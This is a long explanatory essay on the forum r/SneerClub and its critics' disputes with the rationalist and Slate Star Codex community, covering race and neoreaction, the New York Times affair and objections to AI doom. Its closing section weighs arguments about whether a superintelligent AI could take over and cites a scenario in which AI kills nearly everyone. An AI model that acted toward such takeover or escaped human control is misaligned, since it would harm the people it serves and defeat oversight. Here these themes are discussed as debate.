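# r/SneerClub and the Outside Critics of the Slate Star Codex Community

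## What SneerClub is and how it works

r/SneerClub is a forum on Reddit, a discussion site that consists of thousands of volunteer-run boards called subreddits. Its members find things that people in the rationalist community have written and make fun of them. The rationalist community is a movement of people who want to reason more clearly, many of whom also think that advanced AI may do enormous harm. The Reddit forum closed in 2023, and SneerClub now carries on at awful.systems, an independent server.

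Much of what the members mock comes from two places. One is LessWrong, a group blog and forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded in March 2009. Yudkowsky had been writing since 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement to do the most good per unit of money or effort), he moved his old posts to LessWrong to seed the new site. Readers call those posts "the Sequences", the nearest thing LessWrong has to a textbook. LessWrong's members try to apply lessons about bias and probability to whatever interests them. A major interest is AI, which LessWrong's *New User's Guide* calls one of the most important topics for humanity, and perhaps the most important.

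The other place is Slate Star Codex, the blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote from 2013 to 2020, after some years as a regular on LessWrong. It ran long essays on medicine, politics, history and other subjects that interested him. Since 2021 he has written a successor, Astral Codex Ten. Readers, not Alexander, founded r/slatestarcodex, the subreddit for discussing the blog, and until 2019 it had a weekly "Culture War thread" for arguments about race, gender and party politics. *rat traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk about these blogs as a literary genre, argues that the genre has great influence in Silicon Valley and has escaped a long-overdue assessment, though SneerClub had been rudely critiquing it for years.

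### An insult for a name

Reddit has many boards for laughing at bad scholarship, such as r/badhistory, r/badscience and r/badlinguistics. Snoonet's *#badsubhub*, the page of a chat channel for these boards, describes r/badhistory as the respectable r/AskHistorians after a night at the pub. SneerClub is an offshoot of r/badphilosophy, the equivalent board for philosophy. Members generally say that Yudkowsky and LessWrong kept coming up on these boards, often in posts that didn't quite fit any of them, so the regulars made a single board for all such posts.

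SneerClub's founding date is uncertain. The LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* entry gives 2016, but it also quotes the sidebar of r/badphilosophy (the column of text beside the posts), which advertises SneerClub as "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". The better guess is 2015 because people close to the founding wrote that line, though a joke slogan is weak evidence for a date.

The name comes from Yudkowsky, who was trying to explain why a Harry Potter fan-fiction forum disliked *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his own fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. He theorised that a "Sneer Club" forms when people gather to pick on designated targets. In his account, the club attracts people high in the "Dark Triad" (psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), who congratulate each other on every good hit. He thought it hardly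 matters whether the target deserves it. A club that mocks religion draws the same bullies, he wrote, even though God does not exist. He also thought that a club that starts with an easy target will move on to others, and guessed that RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki, had begun with homeopathy and gone on to sneer at everything else, including LessWrong.

SneerClub's founders used this passage as the forum's sidebar. The joke is obvious to members. When a newcomer asked what the forum was for, one member replied, "we are jocks who beat up nerds". Another had to explain that this was a dig at how rationalists see their critics, and that most people on the forum are nerds themselves.

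Many outsiders have taken the sidebar literally. In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022* (2022), a thread on TheMotte, the forum that inherited the Culture War thread, someone asked why SneerClub exists. The main answer was that the sidebar already explained it, since SneerClub's members are what Yudkowsky described and are comfortable admitting it. Another user marvelled that self-styled bullies could be so self-aware. On LessWrong, one member argued that the sidebar broke Reddit's rules. A SneerClub moderator replied that the text was sarcastic and that the rules do not forbid quoting a Yudkowsky comment.

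The moderator is right about the sarcasm. People have long adopted their enemies' insults as badges, and adopting an insult doesn't mean accepting it as true. But Yudkowsky's theory does not depend on how anyone meant the sidebar, and part of it has support from within SneerClub. When another newcomer wondered why the replies were so hostile, a SneerClub commenter answered that any forum for making fun of a group, however much the group deserves it, will attract more than its share of people who are "just hostile by disposition". This is close to Yudkowsky's claim, without the psychiatry. In a later thread, a member granted that one of the forum's targets had suffered "some sneerclub harassment".

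### Find it, post it, sneer

A member posts a link to or an excerpt from a blog post, comment or grant report, usually with a sarcastic line above it. Other members then compete to write something funnier.

In one thread, for example, members mocked an effective altruist grant write-up that proposed giving copies of *Methods of Rationality* to winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad and the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. The member who posted it pointed to the writer's admission that they knew little about the team and did not strongly endorse it, and sarcastically called this the solid research one expects before giving away tens of thousands of dollars. A second member said they had thought people were supposed to be rewarded for winning. A third replied that the losers get two copies, and someone awarded that reply "Quality sneer".

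There is a real point in there about a movement that prides itself on evidence but funded something on very little of it. But nobody has to spell that point out, or has any reason to make the case for the grant, because the format rewards the line about the losers.

Debate is unwelcome, and moderators sometimes remove it. The sidebar at the forum's second home reads, "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." On Reddit, members sent puzzled newcomers to a pinned post and told them to read old threads. When a newcomer suggested that a plain description in the sidebar would save time, a member replied that working out how the Yudkowsky passage applied was a rite of passage. Another member, who wanted a clearer sidebar to bring in more people, was teased with the effective altruist punchline "Eight lives saved per post made" for trying to "grow the movement".

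The forum also serves as an archive of damaging information about the rationalists. In November 2021 a regular gave a podcast interview about them, and in the thread about it a listener joked that SneerClub had never been a serious place. The regular replied that a shocking amount of dirt on the rationalists still turns up there, and elsewhere in the thread mentioned being tempted to answer questions by pointing to what the forum had already collected.

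### Who takes part

SneerClub was never a large group. In a February 2019 blog post, *De-sneering my life*, Scott Aaronson wrote of "two thousand Redditors" who hated him. Aaronson is a computer scientist known for work on quantum computing, a friend of the rationalists and for years a regular target of the forum. His round figure is a poor guide to how many people posted. For comparison, he estimated that the Culture War thread alone drew thousands of comments a week. In autumn 2024, the successor forum on awful.systems showed 969 readers.

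Nobody seems to have surveyed SneerClub's members, but two archived threads give a fair idea of them. In the earlier one, which dates from 2017 or 2018 judging by its references, a reader of r/slatestarcodex asks where SneerClub came from. In the later one, someone looking for a good way to give to charity has searched for "effective altruism" and landed on SneerClub by accident. That thread dates from about 2022, since members mention Alexander's move to a new blog and one visitor links to British population projections from January 2022.

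Former readers of Slate Star Codex are prominent in both. One of them still liked the rationalists' stated goals and found it useful to think in degrees of confidence instead of true and false. But this member thought the essays followed a bad pattern. They would open with a premise presented as obvious, which often it was not, then argue carefully and with good sources to a reactionary conclusion. The member wrote that once you know to look for it, "they do it all the time".

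Other participants know a subject and dislike what amateurs do to it. A former psychology student enjoyed LessWrong's posts on cognitive bias before deciding that Yudkowsky was watering down standard concepts and renaming them. A computer scientist complained of the "butchering of my field". A physicist who works on quantum information praised Aaronson's technical results and linked to threads where members had argued about physics in some detail.

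The newcomer from 2017 or 2018 had noticed a lot of Marxists. A Marxist member said this was because rationalist forums are hostile to Marxism in a way they are not to other ideologies, so Marxists leave with grievances and look for somewhere to air them. Another member said the Marxists were not a majority, just "incredibly verbose and prolific". Members described their shared politics as little more than not being Nazis.

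Some people came for the jokes. One had heard *Methods of Rationality* recommended too many times and called this a "villain origin story". Another claimed to be there only to encourage "a meritocracy of wit".

### Is mockery worth anything?

Aaronson found the forum through a link from Alexander. In November 2017 he published the fullest argument against it, *Not the critic who counts*, which accused members of making a harmless nerd look like a right-wing villain by taking sentences out of context. In one of his examples, a character in a Yudkowsky story says that another character has no reason to be in the plot, and the sneerers take this as proof that Yudkowsky thinks people unlike himself have no reason to exist.

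In his better argument, Aaronson compares SneerClub to RoastMe, a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to be cruel. He noticed that nobody there is so attractive or interesting that the roast fails. Similarly, once you are a SneerClub target, you could remark that it is a nice day and someone would denounce you for forgetting the people who cannot go outside. This is a good point about evidence, because if the mockery would come whatever the target did, a bystander can learn nothing about the target from it. The bystander still has to read the quoted passage to judge whether it is any good.

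Aaronson also thought that a reader who disagrees with a Slate Star Codex essay still learns something about history or a psychiatric drug, while SneerClub offers only sneers. He had expected to find at least one thread where members agreed that Yudkowsky was talking nonsense about AI and then asked whether minds far beyond the human were possible and what they might want, but he wrote that this "never happens."

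Members did sometimes answer outsiders seriously, at least later on. In the thread of about 2022, a newcomer considering a career in AI safety asked why members thought the field was charlatanry. The newcomer got a long, civil reply with reasons to doubt that a superintelligence was possible or would win, followed by career advice. The forum's defenders concede that such exchanges are exceptions. One wrote that the forum was not designed for that kind of criticism, and that most members did not want to spend time arguing with people who should know better.

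A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that harsh criticism is central to the pursuit of knowledge and need not be constructive or useful to the person criticised. The commenter added that satire has a place, and that the post was itself a sneer at people who lacked Aaronson's idea of manners. Aaronson replied that he did not object to harsh criticism of ideas, especially as a starting point for something better. He also described a trap in which anyone who seriously criticises a field soon finds its thoughtful members so keen to talk that the critic becomes one of them, with a few odd opinions. This, he said, was more or less what had happened to him with the rationalists. He meant it as a compliment to them, though a sneerer could take it as a reason to keep a distance.

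Alexander's best-known reply to critics, *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), answers social media criticism from people such as the economist Tyler Cowen and never mentions SneerClub. Alexander imagines an improv actor playing an ignorant critic of economics, who announces that economists think everyone is rational and missed the housing crash. He argues that economists made these criticisms of each other long ago and the public picked them up second-hand, and that the same has happened to rationalists. Critics tell them that nobody is perfectly rational, that expertise matters, that grand rational schemes have ended in disaster and that Spock is a poor role model, but he says rationalists have been telling each other these things from the start. He adds that about a fifth of those over thirty in their latest survey had PhDs. The skulls in the title are those of earlier movements that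 went wrong. Alexander says "we've noticed the skulls", and he accepts that rationalists are surely still making mistakes but expects them at least to be new ones.

The first commenter called this a straw man. Will Wilkinson, one of the critics Alexander had linked to, had instead argued that getting the right answer to everything is typically the wrong goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson elsewhere and that people really did make the silly criticisms, down to using a literal picture of Spock. He probably did receive such criticisms. But people can notice a mistake and keep making it, and the list in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* does little to answer the former reader who had done the homework Alexander asks of critics and who objects to premises slipped in as obvious.

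The LessWrong essay *Typical Sneer Fallacy* makes a related point from inside the movement. Its title names the mistake of dismissing sincere and true criticism because it sounds malicious, and its main example is Yudkowsky. A pseudonymous reviewer with a physics background had written a scathing series on *Methods of Rationality*, and Yudkowsky called the scientific objections fake. One objection was to Harry's claim that breaking the conservation of energy would also break unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that keeps probabilities adding up to one. The essay's writer, also a physicist, sided with the reviewer, who was right because an outside force that varies in time can change a system's energy while unitarity holds. Several commenters disliked the use of Yudkowsky as the example, and one thought the whole essay was an excuse to attack him.

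### "We lost that debate"

In February 2019, Aaronson posted that he had stopped reading SneerClub for good. He had been spending hours on it every week and losing sleep, and he compared its members to someone who lectures you about your exaggerated fear of muggers while mugging you. The most moving defence of the forum came in reply, in a "desperate plea" from an anonymous commenter who had loved Slate Star Codex. For more than two years, the commenter had argued against white nationalists in the Culture War thread, mostly calmly, as the community's ideals recommend. "We lost that debate," the commenter wrote. The other side had more people and endless time, other liberals drifted away, and the insults piled up. The commenter eventually gave up and began reading SneerClub for relief.

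Aaronson had seen racist comments in the thread too, but he had also seen calm replies to them, and he asked how many places online still had such replies. He said that respectable people had sneered at Hitler and at Trump and it had not worked, so perhaps open argument deserved a try. The commenter answered that they had written some of those calm replies themselves. Another reader of Aaronson's blog wrote that he was dangerously naive to ignore SneerClub's criticisms. This reader had joined the forum because the criticisms seemed fundamentally right.

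These are two people's accounts, and losing an argument to a crowd does not show that mockery would have worked better. But the accounts make it hard to believe that everyone on SneerClub simply enjoys cruelty. Other members never thought they owed anyone a debate.

Some time after February 2021, someone asked LessWrong users what one basic thing they would tell SneerClub users to bridge the "worldview gap", and asked SneerClub users the reverse. The poster banned jargon, encouraged diagrams and hokey analogies, allowed condescension, and asked for "cringe-inducingly earnest" answers.

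A SneerClub moderator removed the post, and on LessWrong several members' first instinct was to refuse. One said you might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw excrement at you. Another replied that this was unfair, since a chimpanzee might learn sign language and give a coherent answer. A third tried to explain, discussing how often conventional wisdom has been wrong, but first said that sneerers care only about status. The SneerClub moderator then appeared on LessWrong and called its members "obscenely delusional", which one of them took as confirmation.

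One LessWrong member distinguished people in SneerClub who enjoy the bullying from those who had drifted in and believed what they heard, and thought the second group was worth talking to earnestly and directly. Another doubted that there was a gap to bridge, saying that SneerClub's members understood the LessWrong worldview well enough and "just happen to reject it".

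## The political criticism of Slate Star Codex

Many of the objections SneerClub's members raise are political. They accuse Slate Star Codex and its readers of giving racists and neoreactionaries a respectful hearing. (Neoreaction is an anti-democratic online movement associated with the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug.) They also say that the community's rules of calm, charitable debate helped these people, and that Scott Alexander either shared some of their views or refused to see the problem.

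Critics outside SneerClub make much the same case. Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book about neoreaction, listed what any good overview of Alexander needs to include, and the blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) quotes her list. In her account, Alexander tolerates racist pseudoscience, white supremacists exploit his tolerance, and the community around the blog has become a place where they recruit.

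Either of these charges could be true without the other. White nationalists could fill a forum whose figurehead does not share their views, and a blogger with unpopular private views on race could have readers who lean left.

### The Culture War thread

Much of the argument is about the Culture War thread on r/slatestarcodex, which Alexander did not run. Discussions of Trump, race and gender had begun to take over the subreddit, so the moderators confined them to a single thread so that nobody would come across them by accident. The rest of the subreddit went back to cognitive science and medicine. Alexander recounts in Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019) that the restriction also made the political arguments livelier. The thread attracted people who had never heard of the blog, and came to have its own members and norms.

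The thread's admirers thought it was the most civil place online for such arguments. Alexander fondly listed debates about the socialist case for open borders, carbon taxes in Washington State and the medieval Rule of St Benedict, but admitted he rarely read the thread. He was only an honorary moderator, but people who wanted the thread gone had correctly decided that he was "the weakest link".

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, says critics told his readers and friends that he supported Nazis. (He is Jewish, lost distant relatives in the Holocaust and mostly votes Democrat.) Some posted his real name, which he was trying to keep private. One phoned the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired. He had what he called a nervous breakdown.

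Alexander blamed contributors to a left-wing wiki, who had collected the most offensive things that he or anyone on the Slate Star Codex subreddit had ever said. He also blamed another subreddit, devoted to mocking him and the thread's participants, which had over 2,000 readers. He did not name it, but it is plainly SneerClub. Someone there posted a declaration of victory when the thread closed. He was also upset with friends in the rationalist community who had joined in calling the Slate Star Codex subreddit's users gross.

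He did not accuse SneerClub's members of making the call to the clinic or posting his name. He deliberately left out links and specifics, and acknowledged that this made his story harder to prove. The post is therefore good evidence of why he wanted the thread gone, but it doesn't reliably show who did what to him. He granted that his "own bad opinions" and bad judgment had caused some of the hostility.

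Around October 2018, Scott Alexander asked the moderators to move the culture war thread to a forum unconnected with his blog. One moderator taught at a college and feared for his job if the two stayed linked. The people closest to the thread objected that most of its comments were inoffensive and that they shouldn't give in to terrorists. The vote was 5–4 to close it.

Three moderators who had wanted to keep the thread then founded r/TheMotte, where the top post had 4,243 comments after a week. Alexander advertised the new forum "as a final middle-finger at the people who killed the Culture War thread". Aaronson, who had urged him to cut his ties with the thread, was pleased that the sneerers had lost a weapon without anyone losing freedom of speech. A commenter on Aaronson's post complained that Alexander was trying to make the community bigger while giving up on reining it in. TheMotte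 later moved to its own site. The introduction to its *Culture War Roundup for the week of December 11, 2023* (2023) still contains a request that participants "optimize for light over heat".

### Who dominated the thread?

Alexander denied that the thread was right-wing. In his reader survey, 51% of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Only about 14% viewed Trump even somewhat favourably, compared with his national approval rating of 40%. About 7% identified as alt-right, and one person as a neo-Nazi.

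The 51% to 49% split is less reassuring than it looks, because few of the participants on the right were ordinary conservatives. Alexander wrote that they were more likely to be libertarians or neoreactionaries. Some people who chose the neoreactionary label may never have read Yarvin, though, since the survey defined neoreaction mildly, as putting prosperity and stability ahead of democratic process, with Singapore as the example.

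Alexander also checked ten random comments, and judged four neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. Ten comments are far too few to measure the thread's political balance. Even if two-thirds of its political comments had been right-wing, a sample of six would split evenly or lean left about one time in three. When someone alleged a bias against transgender people, he searched three weeks of threads for mentions of the subject and found five, none hostile. Five is oddly few for thousands of comments a week about topics like gender. Reddit loads only part of a long thread at once, so he may have searched only the comments that had loaded.

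The anonymous commenter who told Aaronson "We lost that debate" had a better objection. The commenter said that if you filter the survey results to frequent commenters, most of them are right-wing.

Both sides' numbers can be true at once. Suppose a forum has 100 users, of whom 60 lean left and write one comment a week each, while 40 lean right and write five each. A survey would find that 60% of users lean left, but someone reading the forum would see mostly comments from the right, because the left writes only 60 of the 260 comments each week, or 23%.

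The commenter acknowledged a gap in the evidence, since the figures on frequent commenters came from the blog's comment section, not from the subreddit. The commenter added that people widely considered the subreddit further right, which is plausible but not a measurement. A defender of the thread cited a different survey of the forum, based on the Political Compass quiz, which had it leaning left. The commenter replied that this quiz is notorious for putting nearly everyone in the same left-libertarian corner.

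Quotations, SneerClub's speciality, do little to show how common appalling comments are. If a thread gets 5,000 comments a week and 1% of them are appalling, that makes 50, or about seven a day. SneerClub could quote all 50 accurately and still tell its readers nothing about the other 4,950. Alexander, as a target of this kind of criticism, had noticed that taboo material may be 1% of a comment section but becomes 100% of what people hear about it. Aaronson wondered whether even the thread's unhappy participants had sought out what outraged them and scrolled past the rest.

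However, testing how the thread treated race requires a sample of the comments about race. A random sample of all comments is not the right test either because, as the anonymous commenter observed, most of them "talk about nothing".

Upvotes are better evidence of a community's views than quotations. A few obsessives can write hundreds of comments, but each Reddit account can vote only once on each comment, so a high score generally means that many people approved. The commenter said that arguments for white nationalism were heavily upvoted while replies to them were downvoted, and linked to a defence of white nationalism that had drawn glowing praise and almost no counterarguments. The commenter admitted that the links were cherry-picked, and some voters may have been rewarding good manners or good prose. The links therefore suggest that a fair number of users applauded some white nationalist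 writing, but not that this was typical. A random sample of comments on race, with their scores, would have been much better evidence of what was typical, but nobody in the exchange had one.

The testimony about the debating rules is more persuasive. Another former participant described facing the same people every week, who used the same studies and the same arguments about methodology to argue for an ethnostate. By this account, calling them white nationalists could get someone banned, and bringing up what they had said before was poor form. The former participant disliked SneerClub's sneering but moved there because it was "a place that would call out a white nationalist as a white nationalist".

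Alexander recognized only part of this problem. He wrote that a polite obsessive with a ten-thousand-word manifesto gives a fair moderator no excuse to delete it, and that enemies will then use it to embarrass the host. The people who left add that reasonable opponents have better things to do than refute the manifesto again every week, so the obsessive eventually argues with whoever is left. Sandifer's account implies that the thread also recruited people, but that is much harder to know without following its readers over time.

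### The New York Times

Alexander had written at length against neoreaction. His *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* disputes, among other things, the neoreactionary claim that crime has soared over the past century. He pointed to the fairly steady homicide rate, which suggests that people simply began reporting more crimes. Even RationalWiki's hostile entry, *Scott Alexander*, says his case is generally regarded as the definitive takedown of neoreaction, though it adds that he later took back some points.

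In 2020, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz began work on an article about Slate Star Codex and told Alexander that it would include his surname. Alexander objected because he feared for his safety and thought it was bad for psychiatric patients to be able to read their doctor's daily thoughts. On 22 June, as Lewis-Kraus (2020) recounted in the New Yorker, he replaced the blog with a short post that began, "So, I kind of deleted the blog." More than 7,500 people signed a petition asking the Times not to publish his name. Alexander left his job and started Astral Codex Ten under his real name before the article appeared.

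In *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (The New York Times, February 2021), Metz quoted the petition and reported that Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a researcher on social networks, worried that Slate Star Codex was letting extremist views trickle into the tech world. Metz also wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who had proposed a link between race and IQ.

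In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander replied that the post in question was about a different subject, his agreement with Murray that telling poor people to learn to code would not solve poverty but a guaranteed basic income might. The paragraph he quoted discusses class and heredity but not race. Metz had also reported that Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander said he had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that years earlier he had crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop quoting it. He believed the article was retaliation for embarrassing the paper.

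Alexander was right about the post that mentioned Murray. A reader of the Times would have assumed that he and Murray agreed about race, but the cited passage does not support that.

Many people who disagreed with one another about politics took Alexander's side. Matthew Yglesias called Metz's article "terrible" in an essay for his newsletter Slow Boring, *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, though he thought Alexander's account of it was too conspiratorial. A Christian opponent of neoreaction wrote in Mere Orthodoxy that many of the people Metz described were "my worst enemies" but deserved better treatment. The economics writer Noah Smith pointed out on his blog Noahpinion that tech companies had backed Black Lives Matter and banned Trump from their platforms. He wrote that the industry had moved away from fascism after a decade of Slate Star Codex.

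Smith's argument looks weaker now. In 2025, The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* reported that Yarvin's old proposals for clearing out the civil service had "eerily anticipated" DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. This is evidence about Yarvin's ideas and part of the tech world, but it doesn't show that anyone got those ideas from Alexander.

*The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, complained that people were fighting over half a dozen separate questions, including whether the Times should have printed the name and whether it had misrepresented the blog. Separating them is useful because what came out next bears on a third question, what Alexander actually thought.

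### The 2014 email

Soon after the article appeared, Topher Brennan, an acquaintance of Alexander's, posted screenshots of an email from Alexander dated 20 February 2014. When the journalist Eric Newcomer asked both men about it for *Weekend reading*, Brennan said the screenshots were "100% real" and Alexander declined to comment. The email is probably genuine, since Alexander could easily have denied a forgery.

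*The Scott Alexander Email*, by segyges, reproduces the text with a hostile commentary. Alexander was trying to convince Brennan that reading neoreactionaries was not a waste of time. His first point was that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct." HBD stands for "human biodiversity", the idea that human groups, including races, differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. One of his links went to a long post arguing that the gap in IQ scores between black and white Americans is probably highly heritable. He told Brennan never to repeat this to anyone, and threatened to leave the internet or "seek some sort of horrible revenge" if Brennan did.

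He also called neoreactionary writing "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". Among the nuggets he counted HBD, some history of the Second World War and the crime figures, though his own FAQ had explained away much of the rise in crime. He hoped neoreactionaries would drop their talk of monarchy and feudalism and keep their criticisms of class and social justice, which he thought correct. He wrote that becoming a reactionary himself "would both be stupid" and make it harder to spread the good parts of their thought to everyone else. He thought the best way to spread them was to praise them while criticising the stupid parts. He also mentioned that posts on neoreaction or gender got about five times his usual traffic.

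In the commentary, segyges concludes that Alexander publicly took the opposite of his real position, and that the FAQ was a way of promoting what it attacked. This goes too far. Both privately and publicly, Alexander thought monarchy and feudalism were garbage. The commentary also attributes to him a belief in white "supremacy", which he did not write, and treats a link about the decline of modern poetry as a likely hint about black students at universities.

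But the plain text of the email is damaging enough. Alexander's defenders say that learning from neoreactionaries is not the same as endorsing them. That is a fair defense of most of the email, but not of the part about HBD, where he gave his own opinion and asked for it to stay secret. The email also makes his reply to the Times look evasive. Metz had used bad evidence to hint that Alexander agreed with Murray about race. Alexander called this a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood", yet seven years earlier he had privately thought that something like Murray's view was probably partly right. He may have changed his mind in between, but if so, the reply would have been a good place to say it.

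### Race and Yarvin since 2024

In October 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad, who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, published a long overview of Alexander's engagement with HBD on Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. Readers on the EA Forum and LessWrong argued over whether Thorstad had quoted Alexander out of context.

In a January 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended the national IQ estimates of Richard Lynn, a scientist whose critics objected to his methods and his racist opinions. Lynn's figures ran from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. Alexander argued that anti-racists ought to welcome them. Black Americans average about 85 on IQ tests and white Americans 100. He reasoned that if genes explained the whole gap, Malawians should also score about 85, since their genes are roughly similar. If they score 60, something else must account for the other 25 points,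 and hunger, parasitic worms and poor schooling are obvious candidates. A very low score for Malawi would therefore be a reason to expect large gains from better food, health care and education.

This is a real argument against the view that racial gaps in IQ are entirely genetic. But as Alexander noted, practically nobody holds that view, and Murray's own estimate is 50%. Alexander also claimed that anyone who doubts Lynn and puts Malawi in the 80s should accept a genetic explanation. That does not follow, because you can doubt Lynn's figure without having one of your own. You might doubt it because his samples were often unrepresentative, or because the tests may not measure the same thing in people with little schooling. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, Alexander conceded that the effect of schooling on test performance was the most important factor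 he had left out. He had added it ten minutes after publishing, when commenters reminded him.

The post is a good example of what each side sees in him. His defenders can cite his arguments for the importance of environment and for charity to poor countries, as well as his public corrections. Critics can point out that he took Lynn's numbers seriously and credited Emil Kirkegaard, a blogger on race and intelligence, with clearing up one of his difficulties. He also expressed a grudge against the New York Times by listing "writing for the New York Times" among the jobs that a person with an IQ of 60 could do.

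Alexander has been harder on Yarvin. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, a May 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, he accused Yarvin of abandoning his own principles to support Trump. The younger Yarvin had warned that right-wing populism leads to something like Hitler. The dictator he imagined would never stand for election, would answer to a board of directors who could fire him, and would rule a small state, one of many, that people could easily leave. Alexander listed sixteen such conditions and gave the Trump administration a score of zero.

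He also attacked Yarvin's favourite comparison, between a country and a company with a powerful chief executive. The United States government stops the head of Apple from keeping all the profits. A president who controls the police and the army has no such authority above him, and the separation of powers exists to deal with that problem.

Alexander does not endorse Yarvin's current politics here, but he called the early blog "cool, edgy" and said he had disagreed with it while hoping neoreactionaries would "take the good parts, ditch the rest". This is close to what he told Brennan in 2014, without the part about race. Critics who see nothing good in a plan for dictatorship will find his account a weak defence.

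Critics have also continued to make the broader charge against the community since the Culture War thread ended. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the rationalists of incubating "race science, and an affection for autocracy", and argues that this matters now that people from the movement are asking the public to trust them on AI. Thorstad points to the guest lists of Manifest, an annual forecasting conference popular with rationalists. In 2023 the organisers invited the right-wing writer Richard Hanania to speak, then changed the talk to a book signing after protests. The next year they invited him back as a special guest, and Yarvin hosted an unofficial afterparty.

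## The criticism of AI doom and effective altruism

SneerClub's other main subject is what rationalists believe about AI. "AI doom" is the critics' name for the view that advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. Members attack it as bad science, bad arithmetic, misdirected charity, religion and advertising, often all in one comment. For instance, the long reply to the would-be AI safety researcher in the thread of about 2022 covered doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, invented probabilities, and worthier careers. Some of these objections could be right and others wrong. AI could be a real danger even if the movement warning about it is religious or the charities working on it are wasteful.

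### Could a superintelligence exist, and would it win?

That reply linked to Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. People still share it, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it again in June.

Cegłowski was criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the argument famous. As Cegłowski summarises it, minds exist and brains are ordinary matter, so a machine could think. Nothing caps intelligence at the human level, and computers can still get much faster. A thinking machine would work at the speed of electronics, and improving itself would help it achieve whatever goals it had. Once it was as good as people at designing AI, it could redesign itself repeatedly and soon become far more intelligent than they are.

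Cegłowski doubted that intelligence is a single quantity, like processor speed, that a designer can keep increasing. He said human intelligence might be a trade-off, and a much smarter mind might be crippled by despair. He also doubted that the smarter side always wins. His examples were that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. He did not believe in a brilliant machine that cares only about making paper clips, because complex minds probably have complex motives. He also argued that much of what we call intelligence belongs to a civilisation. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, it would be centuries before anyone there made a chip.

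The trade-off objection sets too high a standard, because an AI would only need to surpass people at things that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. A cat can resist being put in a carrier, but people still decide where cats live and whether they breed. Complex motives are not much comfort either, because humans have them and have wiped out many species. Cegłowski's best example is the desert island, since an AI would need factories, electricity and people to run them, which would slow a takeover down. But an AI on the internet could use what everyone else has built.

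He also made the more technical objection that AI in 2016 was succeeding because people trained fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and he saw nowhere in such a network to make the tweaks that runaway self-improvement needs. He compared an AI improving itself this way to a person becoming a great neurosurgeon by operating on their own brain.

Models now help to build their successors by doing some of the work of AI laboratories. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is not yet a runaway process. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

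The reply from about 2022 advised leaving superintelligence to science fiction writers, because "We're nowhere near being able to create any of those things". Another commenter in the thread compared making AI safe to guaranteeing every nation fair access to a space elevator, which nobody can build or is trying to build. That was a poor comparison even then, since OpenAI and DeepMind were openly trying to build human-level AI. It looks much worse since October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Nobody has built a machine that outclasses people at everything, but the reply was wrong to say we were nowhere near it.

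Sceptics can still argue that today's language models will stall, but that would not settle the debate over superintelligence. A commenter on Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, who works on superintelligence safety, agrees that language models won't lead to superintelligence but strenuously denies that this is a reason to stop talking about it.

In April 2025 Scott Alexander and several forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. This is a serious problem for the deadly ending, but it has little bearing on the scenario's timeline.

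The forecasters have changed their dates more than once. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Shortly before, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Estimates that change this much are imprecise, but anyone who mocked the scenario in 2025 because 2027 seemed absurdly early now has weaker grounds for doing so.

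### The invented numbers

The 2022 reply also complained that rationalists make up the chance of catastrophe based on what feels right. They then multiply that chance by a very large number of lives, so a small change in the guess can reverse the conclusion.

At $5,000 for each death prevented, a donor with $10 million could save 2,000 people through a good malaria charity. If the donor instead funded AI safety research that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of the eight billion people alive in expectation, meaning on average across all possible outcomes. If the research lowered the chance by only one in ten billion, it would save 0.8 of a life. The two options break even at one in four million, and nobody knows how to measure whether a grant achieves more or less than that.

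Nick Bostrom counted up to 10^52 possible future people as well as the living. With that many lives at stake, almost any reduction in existential risk does more good than almost any other charity. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that a donation might cut the risk by 10^-17 or by 10^-66, and that nobody could tell which.

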